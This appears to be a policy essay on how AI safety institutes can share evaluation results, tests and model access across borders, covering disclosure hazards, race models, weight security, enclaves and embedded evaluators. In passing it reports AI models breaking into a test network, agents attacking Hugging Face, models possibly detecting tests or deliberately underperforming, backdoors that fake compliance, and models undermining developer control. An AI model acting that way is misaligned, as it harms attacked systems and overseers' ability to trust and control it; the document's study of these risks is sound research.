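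But transcripts contain the attack itself, and they are hard to redact. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Even if much of this was the model rereading its own notes, nobody could check all of it by hand before release. The realistic options may be to give vetted evaluators the full transcripts or to give the public short extracts.

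The innermost layer is the *flaws the models found*. Some may exist only in the simulated network, like the mistake in AISI's setup, which the institute could describe safely because no real company has that network. When a flaw is in software that real companies use, the software's maker needs every detail, but its customers are at risk until they install a fix, so security researchers usually tell the maker first and publish later. AISI's systems ran software patched only to some point before September 2026, so companies that keep up with their updates may already have fixed some of these flaws.

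An international group could therefore share the result, the cost and the general method with everyone, and debate only whether to share the transcripts and the flaws. This approach would not prevent harm from an idea hazard, such as a biological finding that is dangerous even without its details.

### Testing without the dangerous questions

AI testers would like to run the same tests everywhere, as climate modelling centres do with their experiments. But a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon may contain questions that nobody should publish, and an answer key that would be even more dangerous to share.

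Instead of asking about dangerous knowledge directly, testers can use *proxy questions*, which cover knowledge close to it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) published 3,668 such multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, after removing material that was too sensitive to release. Anyone can run the test on any model and check the score.

The most important assumption behind a proxy test is that its score tracks how dangerous a model is, and other researchers can't easily check this. A model might know all the neighbouring biology and still be unable to help with a weapon, or do badly on the proxy and be dangerous anyway. To test the assumption, someone has to give the same models the real questions and compare the scores. That person can't publish the real questions, so other researchers can replicate the proxy test but have to trust the comparison.

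Another substitute is a *sequestered test set*, a collection of questions that one organisation keeps private and uses to test other people's models. This keeps dangerous material from attackers and stops developers from training on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Suppose a model can answer 40% of a test's questions without having seen them, but a fifth of the questions have leaked into its training data and it has memorised the answers. It will get all of that fifth and 40% of the rest right, for a score of 52%. Bucknall and colleagues note that such overlap has raised doubts about published scores.

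When test questions are kept private, outsiders can't check them for bad wording or wrong answers, or run the test again. The organisation that holds the questions may also have trouble keeping them private, because testing a model on its developer's computers means sending the questions there. Bucknall and colleagues mention early prototypes of secure testing environments that could keep the questions hidden.

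A tester can also publish half the questions and keep the other half private. If a model does much better on the public half, it has probably seen those questions before. But each half gives a less precise score than the full set would. A score of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points on 200 questions and about 10 on 100.

Tests like Zero Energy make the problem worse. According to Thesis9, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and plans to use it on other companies' models. If AISI published the whole test network, another institute could rerun the test, but developers could also prepare their models for it. If AISI keeps it private, an institute abroad that wants to check the result must build its own network, and nobody will know whether the two are equally hard. Even AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier networks.

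A second test would be useful because even a perfect score leaves some doubt. A model with a 78% chance of breaking in on each run would still succeed in all twelve runs about 5% of the time.

### When the partner is a rival

Thurnherr had in mind a network made up largely of friendly governments. Bucknall and colleagues, who include Thurnherr, asked the harder question of what countries could safely work on with a rival. They assessed four areas of research for four risks: joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than one's own country, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm.

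| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable, if both sides already know the facts they check | Chip designs, data-centre security | Backdoors that fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Little, unless the protocols are very detailed | States may bend standards to suit themselves |
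| Infrastructure | Possible, though perhaps only slightly | Less likely, because all partners can use it | National computing systems | Misuse of shared computers, tampering |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly | Elicitation methods | Knowledge of cyberattacks and weapons | Access to models and test systems |

*Verification* means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. *Protocols* are written procedures and good practices, such as how to report an incident. Bucknall and colleagues judged both easier than building shared infrastructure or evaluating models together, because a partner verifying a claim only has to learn whether it is true, and partners writing a protocol write down what they all already know. An evaluation, by contrast, is meant to discover something new about what a model can do, which may be exactly what a rival wants to learn.

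This is partly persuasive, but the safest kinds of verification may not be the useful ones. A government that suspects a rival of secretly training a dangerous model will want to inspect its data centres, and inspectors might learn what chips are there and how the guards work. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge this, and they describe current methods for proving that an AI system meets a specification as inadequate for language models, so one of the attractive options was not ready in 2025. Open development, with rewards for finding bugs, could help partners catch a hidden backdoor, but it would not make the inspections less revealing.

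Two countries can agree fairly easily on a protocol for developers to test their models before release and stop if the risk is too high. But to decide well what counts as too high, they need evidence about what models can do. That evidence comes from evaluations, the area where rivals find it hardest to cooperate. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that states use standard-setting to promote their own interests, and that politics could damage the science.

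Bucknall and colleagues ranked the areas only by risk, not by how much the world would gain from cooperation in each, and they say that their ranking is no reason to avoid the two riskiest. Joint evaluations might be more valuable than joint protocols. Some evaluations are also easy to share, such as tests of whether a model gives false or biased answers in different languages, for which foreign partners would be especially useful.

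Infrastructure looks riskier to share here than in Thurnherr's paper, mainly because the category here includes shared computers, which a partner could use to train a dangerous model. The two papers agree that sharing testing software alone carries little risk.

### Safety research that makes models more capable

Unlike most of the hazards discussed so far, capability externalities can cause harm without a criminal or a hostile state. Even if everyone involved means well, companies may use safety research to build more powerful models before anyone knows how to control them.

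Safety research can make AI more capable in two ways. Sometimes safety and capability are nearly the same thing, as when a model learns to follow instructions more accurately and so becomes both safer and more useful. In other cases, developers use a safety discovery for another purpose. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a dangerous enough gain in capability may be a reason not to do the research at all, even without foreign partners.

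The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit and one of the oldest groups working on AI risk, acted on this worry more than most groups. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", so results would stay inside MIRI unless someone specifically decided to release them. MIRI feared that insights into how to build AI safely would also help others build powerful AI faster. It also wanted its researchers to be able to think without stopping to ask whether each idea was safe to publish.

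In 2020 MIRI announced that the research had largely failed. The ideas might have failed in public too, so this does not prove that the secrecy was a mistake. But MIRI had published so little of the work that outsiders had no good way to tell whether it had been dangerous, or to suggest what might have made it succeed.

The dispute has since moved to methods that companies use. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped turn language models into popular products. Critics say that by developing it, safety researchers sped up the AI race they were worried about. Paul Christiano, who had worked on the method at OpenAI, replied in 2023 that it had changed the pace of AI only slightly, because others would soon have developed something similar. He also argued that researchers needed it as a basis for more ambitious safety work.

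*Interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, raises the same problem. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever word followed it then will come next. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used a task based on this finding to help design a new kind of language model. This is a clear case of safety-motivated work contributing to capabilities, though a modest one, since the new design was a possible alternative to the standard one, not a large improvement on it.

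Soares wrote in 2023 that he still supported interpretability research, but that researchers should stop publishing it if they came to understand models well enough to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued that there was no general answer. They proposed publishing work with little potential to advance capabilities, and first showing the rest to a small circle of trusted people and organisations.

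The last suggestion is sensible within one laboratory or one country. Deciding whom to trust is harder across borders, because the people best able to use a new safety method often work for the companies most likely to build a stronger model with it. An institute that found a way to make models plan more reliably might want every leading developer to have it for safety's sake, but sharing it would also improve those developers' products.

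## Whether withholding results reduces harm

The case against an open programme depends on the assumption that withholding dangerous results makes people safer. It often does, but if criminals already trade a jailbreak, an institute that hides it protects nobody and leaves the developer unable to fix it.

### Marginal harm

*Marginal harm* is the harm a disclosure adds beyond what people could already do with available information. The idea became prominent in disputes over whether companies should publish their models' weights. Some researchers warned that models with published weights could give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the same information was already on the internet.

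Kapoor and colleagues proposed a way to estimate how much a model adds to the risk of misuse. An analyst names the attacker and the method, then describes the harm and the defences that exist without the model. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model increases that harm, assesses how easily new defences could counter the increase, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete.

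One of their estimates shows how fast such work goes out of date. In early 2024 they judged that open models' ability to find software flaws automatically added little risk, partly because they knew of no attacker who had successfully used one for this. They explicitly assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Less than three years later, AISI watched models break into its hardened network without help.

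Withholding a test result can delay harm but increase the total. Suppose testers find a trick that would let criminals carry out ten successful attacks a month, and criminals would discover it themselves in five months. Defenders need two months to build and install a fix once they hear of the trick. If the testers publish now, criminals have two months before the fix arrives, enough for 20 attacks. If the testers keep quiet, there are no attacks for five months, but once criminals find the trick, defenders take perhaps a month to notice and two more to fix it, which allows 30 attacks.

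If no fix exists, publication starts the attacks five months early, which adds 50 attacks, so secrecy is clearly better. If there is a fix, the best plan is to tell only the defenders until they have installed it, which security researchers call coordinated disclosure. These numbers are hypothetical, and real testers could only guess at theirs, but the most important guess is usually whether anyone can fix the problem.

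### When publication helps defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain what determines whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have learned the same thing anyway, or if they cannot use it. The attackers who gain most are therefore those skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it, a range of skill Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A large intelligence agency may be above this range and an untrained teenager below it.

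Who becomes able to cause harm depends on what the researchers publish. A new scientific insight mostly helps experts who could not quite have reached it themselves. Working code helps less skilled people, since experts could write their own from the paper. Model weights help people who lack the money to train a model.

Publishing a result does little for defenders who already know it. If it is new to them, its value depends on whether a good defence exists and how easily that defence can be distributed. Disclosing a software flaw helps defenders because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and computers install it automatically over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects less.

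Other flaws are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but people in computer security, the researcher's own field, were used to publishing such things. Uranium enrichment is a more extreme case, because a centrifuge blueprint helps a country build a bomb but does not help its neighbour defend against one.

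Shevlane and Dafoe thought that the weaknesses AI exploits were often harder to fix than software flaws, and more like flaws in locks. They described criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, which no software patch can change. Software that detects AI output might help, but attackers can use it too. When researchers used a detector to filter fake news written by a model called Grover, the articles that got past it were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

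Many of the most worrying recent findings about AI concern hacking, and these can partly be handled like ordinary software flaws. If a model finds a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can patch it. But a patch doesn't stop cheap models from finding other flaws, so every company has to improve its own defences, which is slow and expensive. An institute might therefore publish a flaw soon after it is patched, but be more careful about publishing the method that made the model so good at finding it.

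Researchers often defend publishing a result by arguing that somebody else will publish it soon. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask what they would want the whole field to do, because otherwise every laboratory could use the same excuse. This is a good rule for an international group whose members can agree to wait, but it works less well with outsiders. If a company outside the agreement will publish the same result next month, the group delays publication by a month by withholding it.

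### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose, but it released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the gaps between releases gave it time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew.

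Some of this research in effect estimated marginal harm. OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from each version of GPT-2. The May model scored 6.07 out of 10, the August model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small increase from the August model to the full model made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Other partners showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" by November, and acknowledged that motivated people could build such a model without its help.

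By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show that withholding GPT-2 was futile. Another researcher, Conor Leahy, announced that he would release a replica in defiance of OpenAI, but decided against it after talking to the company and other researchers, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

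OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 is weak evidence about whether secrecy works. The lack of misuse might mean that the delay helped, but smaller versions were public throughout and caused no obvious trouble, so the full model was probably not very dangerous. The episode is better evidence about how long a company can keep such a lead. OpenAI had published a paper describing the model, and within about six months several groups had built comparable models.

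Later developers also released models in stages, with mixed results. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before it published the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple. About two months later Anthropic put Mythos on general sale with added safeguards. Unlike OpenAI, which had hoped to learn whether GPT-2 was dangerous, Anthropic already thought Mythos was, and used the delay to let defenders repair their software.

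### The case for telling people what models can do

In 2023, Paul Christiano argued for more openness about capabilities in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. It covers the tasks evaluators set, the scores models get, and descriptions of what models do well and badly. Christiano was even willing to share small improvements in the design of AI agents where evaluators could not easily separate these from the results.

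The argument against withholding results is that people who underestimate AI prepare badly for it. A company that thinks its model is weak will not pay to guard the weights. Even a careful company may wrongly assume that its model cannot tell a test from real use. Governments mostly react to what AI can do, so they react late if they find out late. Christiano thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

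The main harm from publishing results is that it speeds up AI progress, since impressive results attract investors and give researchers ideas. Christiano thought this harm was modest, because the people advancing AI fastest already know what their models can do and publication mostly informs everyone else. Faster progress now also uses up easy improvements that would otherwise come later. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI agents by one day would slow later progress by half a day, and that a day would be at least twice as valuable then because safety researchers would have more powerful systems to study. On those figures, the time gained later roughly makes up for the time lost now. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration.

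I find the argument about governments persuasive, but the ratio is not enough to decide what AI safety institutes should publish. Christiano was writing mainly about the risk of AI takeover, where the danger comes from the AI itself rather than from an attacker who reads the report. For a finding about biological weapons, institutes would also have to count the harm from readers who want to use it. The ratio also leaves out how a rival government might respond to learning that it is nearly level.

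### What rivals do when they know the score

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied that response with a mathematical model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, earlier circulated as *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In the model, two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a fixed research capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is *x* − *s*.

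The state with the better performance is more likely to win. Its chance is

1 / (1 + e^(−*md*))

where *d* is its lead in performance and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. When *m* is zero, the race is a coin toss. When *m* is very large, the slightest lead wins. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. A safe victory by the rival is worth 1 minus the *enmity* between the two, so at an enmity of 1 a state would as soon have a disaster as lose.

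Suppose two equally capable states with an enmity of 1 both choose full safety. Each wins half the time, for an expected value of 0.5. If one of them cuts its safety to 0.8, it gains a lead of 0.2. With a decisiveness of 1, its chance of winning rises only to 55%, and its expected value falls to 0.44 because it may cause a disaster. With a decisiveness of 10, its chance rises to 88% and its expected value to 0.70. Cutting safety is now the better choice, and the rival has the same incentive.

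What the states know about each other also changes how much safety they choose:

| What each state knows | How it chooses safety | Where the danger comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | Both states choose the same level | High decisiveness and enmity |
| Only its own capability | More capable states take more care | Weak states that win by cutting corners |
| Both capabilities | The choice depends on the gap | States that are nearly level |

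Disaster is never more likely when states know nothing about capabilities, including their own, than when each knows only its own. Whether learning each other's capabilities reduces the risk depends on decisiveness, meaning how strongly a lead determines who wins. When capabilities are public, a state that is far behind has little reason to take risks, but two states that are close may both drop their precautions. In the extreme case where the slightest lead wins and enmity is 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead can maintain full safety, but one that is only 0.09 ahead cuts its safety to 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. In one set of simulations, public information was safer up to a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it.

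Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles but kept the true number secret. This secrecy sped up the race, because the US Air Force believed it was far behind and the United States hurried to build more missiles. The United States had 40 missiles in 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had four. Openness also sped up the race when the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and the Americans saw that they were close behind and rushed to catch up.

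This is a good reply to Christiano. If the AI race is decisive and the leaders are close, publishing test results could lead both to cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when progress is fast and predictable. That describes AI better now than in 2023, when they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. But companies publish their own scores and sell their models to anyone, including rivals, so an institute that withholds its results on a released model hides little about who is ahead. The reply is stronger for unreleased models, whose results competitors cannot look up.

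The model omits much that matters for AI safety research. The only information in it is how capable each state is, so it does not include jailbreaks or virus recipes, criminals who might use them, or defenders who might fix vulnerabilities. The states cannot choose what to reveal, spy on each other, or make agreements. *The IAEA Solution* analyses one such agreement, in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. More safety also always means less speed in the race model, so the states cannot gain from joint research that would let them improve safety with less delay.

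In the basic version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When they let the loser's carelessness cause one too, as it surely could with AI, the race became more dangerous regardless of what the states knew. In a plain-language summary, they warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

### How long a secret lasts

Withholding a finding stops helping once attackers get it some other way. For findings about what an AI model can do, a rough guide to how long that takes is the time until anyone can download an equally capable model.

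AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. AISI gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. It looked for an earlier closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of 4 months.

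AISI also ran longer tests in simulated networks. One of them, a 32-step attack on a company, would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost 7 months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months using 291 tasks.

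In December AISI checked whether open models had kept pace with the large jump that closed models made in the spring of 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a Chinese model, whose weights came out in November, with one that Anthropic released in June. The two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, so the lag between closed and open models had stayed roughly the same.

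If models that anyone can run at home keep catching up with closed models within months, permanent secrecy about what a closed model can do has little advantage over a fixed embargo. Suppose the lag is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 7 months, for an average of 5.5. A four-month embargo then covers almost three quarters of the average lag. Once anyone can run a similar model, secrecy mostly keeps information from defenders.

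Even four months may be too long to withhold results. AISI describes the lag before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare, but they can hardly prepare for something nobody has told them about. If companies need three months to improve their security and open models catch up in four, testers can withhold results for at most one month, unless they warn the companies privately.

But the lag between models does not directly measure how long a finding stays unknown. Some findings spread sooner, because other people can test a closed model as soon as it goes on sale. Christiano recalls that within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered the trick of having a model reason step by step. An attacker who gets past a closed model's safeguards or steals its weights does not have to wait for another model to catch up.

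Some secrets last much longer than others. Mythos found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. Nobody had to keep it secret, because people had apparently failed to notice it until a better tool came along. A dangerous virus sequence also does not become harmless when open AI models improve. This was part of the problem with two bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012, since no waiting period would have made their methods safe. A fixed embargo suits test scores and most elicitation tricks, but someone should have to make the case for releasing a biological recipe, however much time has passed.

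### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes results harder to check. In 2019, ML researchers complained that they could not easily replicate or verify OpenAI's work on GPT-2. Companies also regularly retire closed models, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, so outside researchers who want to repeat an experiment may no longer have access to the model. If the original testers also withheld their method, others cannot tell whether a surprising score came from the model or from a mistake in the test.

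Secrecy also makes people repeat work. The groups that replicated GPT-2 spent time and computing power rebuilding something OpenAI already had. OpenAI found it hard to talk to these groups, because the groups' systems were proprietary and it was often unclear whom to ask. Some repetition is useful, since two teams that independently get the same result are more likely to be right, but nobody learns that they agree if both keep the result to themselves.

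The most serious drawback of withholding results may be that governments make policy on evidence they cannot check. When Anthropic restricted Mythos, it supported the decision with striking examples of bugs the model had found, but most outsiders could not try the model. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus took the model's general release two months later as a sign that the panic had been overdone. Another explanation is that the safeguards and the head start for defenders had worked. AISI's own tests showed one of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, which supports the claim that the model was unusually capable, but the tests cannot show whether two months was the right delay.

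The Chinese model that AISI tested in December is a similar case. Its developer, Moonshot, announced in October that it had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Maier noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that nobody outside the company could check its figures until it published the weights. Now that the weights are out, researchers in any country can test the model, but people who want to use it for hacking can also get it.

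## Studying a model abroad without releasing its weights

Publishing the weights, as Moonshot did, is the simplest way to open a model to foreign scientists. But developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), and no government can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

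Climate scientists who distrust another country's readings can take their own, because the atmosphere passes over every country. The most capable AI models, however, belong to a few companies. A scientist in Brazil who doubts OpenAI's claims about GPT-6.2 Astra can put questions to the public version, but needs OpenAI's permission to do anything more. OpenAI then has to decide how much access to give someone who might lose the weights or pass them on.

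### Who might steal the weights

A company can let more outsiders near a model if it is good at *weight security*, which means protecting the weights from theft and unauthorised copying. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five levels of it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a company should be able to stop:

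1. an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000
2. a professional hacker with a few weeks and up to $10,000
3. a criminal gang, or an insider at the company
4. a leading state hacking agency on a routine operation
5. the same agency when the theft is a top priority, with years to spend and up to $1 billion

RAND's scale rates attackers by their staff, money and time, and AI has since let attackers do more with the same amount of each. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical break-in to AISI's test network cost well under the $1,000 that the scale gives an amateur. That network had no defenders, so an amateur probably can't steal from an AI company this way. But a company that met the second level in 2024 may need better defences to stop the same attackers now.

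Outsiders can't easily tell which of RAND's security levels the leading developers have reached in 2026, because a company that described its defences in detail would help thieves. Anthropic said in 2025 that the security standard for its strongest models aimed to stop organised criminals but not state hackers who specifically targeted the company, which puts it somewhere around the third level. Developers have presumably improved their security since then, but the public mostly has to rely on what they report.

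If a powerful government can steal the weights anyway, excluding its scientists from a joint project protects the weights less than it seems to. However, every additional organisation that holds the weights gives thieves another target. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that stored a copy of an unreleased model would have had much more to lose.

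### What each kind of access can show

Foreign researchers may not need a copy of a model's weights to study it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out which tests each kind of access allows. The table below adapts its categories to a researcher working from abroad. *Activations* are the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and *fine-tuning* means training a finished model a little further.

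| Access | Questions it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | What does the model do when asked? Does it refuse harmful requests? | Rare failures, and abilities the model does not show |
| Activations | Does the model recognise that it is in a test? What is it working out before it answers? | What further training could bring out |
| Fine-tuning | Does the model have hidden dangerous abilities? How easily could someone remove its safeguards? | How the company trained it and how staff use it |
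| On-site work | Did training reward bad behaviour? Would the company's monitors catch it? | Whatever the company keeps from its visitors |
| Possession of the weights | All the questions about the model itself, for as long as the researcher likes | How the company trained it and how staff use it |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an auditor should accept nothing less than the ability to query a model, because queries give concrete evidence about the particular system. A tester can also repeat a query thousands of times, which is hard to do with a company's hiring managers, and can reuse the test when the developer changes the model's design.

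Querying a model is a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one request in a million. A tester who tries 10,000 random requests has only about a 1% chance of seeing it, but if a company serves ten million requests a day, it will happen about ten times a day. With access to the model's internals, a tester can search directly for requests that cause the failure. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw.

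"Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" lists ten ways to test a model itself, four of which require only queries. All ten are possible with *de facto white-box access*, in which the researcher can run any process on the model through an interface but can't copy the weights. A foreign institute therefore loses little by not having its own copy. The main loss is independence, because the developer can end the access or retire the model before anyone has repeated the experiment.

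To answer some questions, researchers need access to the company's records and staff more than to its model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught problems like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, because they began much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it. Foreign researchers who test only the released version will learn nothing about that period, even with full access to its weights.

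### Interfaces, enclaves and proofs

*Structured access* means letting outsiders use or study a model through a controlled interface without giving them its weights. The model stays on the developer's computers, which run the experiments researchers send in and return the results. The developer can limit and log what each researcher does.

Letting outsiders test a model without giving them its weights is already common. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside testers access to early versions of models, including some with fewer safeguards. A few testers could also read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to check whether it was deliberately doing badly on tests.

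The researcher has to trust that the model behind the interface is the one the company uses, and has to send the test questions to the company. OpenAI offered not to keep the data of testers who needed that protection, but a government with secret questions about biological weapons may not want to rely on a foreign company's promise.

A *secure enclave* could protect both sides. It is a sealed-off part of a computer chip that runs a program on data which even the computer's owner can't read. A British institute could use one to test an American company's model like this:

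1. The company supplies the weights and the institute supplies the questions, both encrypted.
2. Both sides inspect the program that will run the test, and agree on what it may report, such as a single score.
3. The chip produces a signed statement that it is running exactly that program.
4. Both sides check the statement, then send the enclave the keys to their data.
5. The enclave runs the test, reports the score and erases the rest.

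A secure testing environment hides the weights from the institute and the questions from the company. Both still have to trust the chip's maker, which is harder when their countries are rivals and the chip comes from one of them. The institute must also trust that the company supplied the right model. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues knew of only early prototypes of such environments.

An enclave that reports only a score would erase the transcripts an institute would need to explain a disagreement like the one between AISI and Irregular.

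A *cryptographic proof* relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip. The company first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, a short number that would change if anyone altered the file but doesn't reveal its contents. The institute then sends its questions, and the company runs the model on its own computers. It returns the answers with a proof that a model with that fingerprint produced them. The institute can check the proof without seeing the weights.

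This method protects the weights but not the questions, since the company has to read them to run the model. It also doesn't show that customers get the same model, unless the company attaches proofs to the answers it sells. The proofs can also take too long to produce. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove a computation by a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. This might be fast enough for a short list of questions, but a hacking test involves many such computations, often with a much larger model.

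Enclaves and proofs work best for narrow questions that both sides can write down beforehand. A government might use them to confirm a score that a foreign company has announced. They are less suited to an investigator who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model and needs to explore it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 two American companies gave outside evaluators internal access. One of them, Anthropic, had given six people from METR access comparable to an employee's by October, and it cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see this information instead and publish their conclusions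 with as much of the evidence as they can.

The first major results came out on 5 November. According to AP (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states such high-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

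METR could also disagree publicly with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outside readers could hardly have reached that judgment themselves, and they still can't fully check it.

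In a March review, METR (2026) counted five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. The November redactions are harder to classify, because a secret that would speed up competitors is valuable to Anthropic and may also be hazardous if a faster race is dangerous. Judging from this small sample, companies withhold information much more often to stay ahead of competitors than to keep dangerous instructions from criminals. A foreign government might reasonably object to losing evidence for commercial reasons.

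#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. It chose four organisations, each with a specific task:

- *Apollo Research*, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them.
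- *METR* is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.
- *Transluce*, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks to review the company's internal tests for problems such as deception.
- *Goodfire*, a company that specialises in interpretability, is examining what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

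Evaluators' rights to publish vary. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information but not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

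Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out stricter limits. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although outsiders know least about those models. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation, and Transluce will tell the public which requests OpenAI refused.

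Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the programme fell far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

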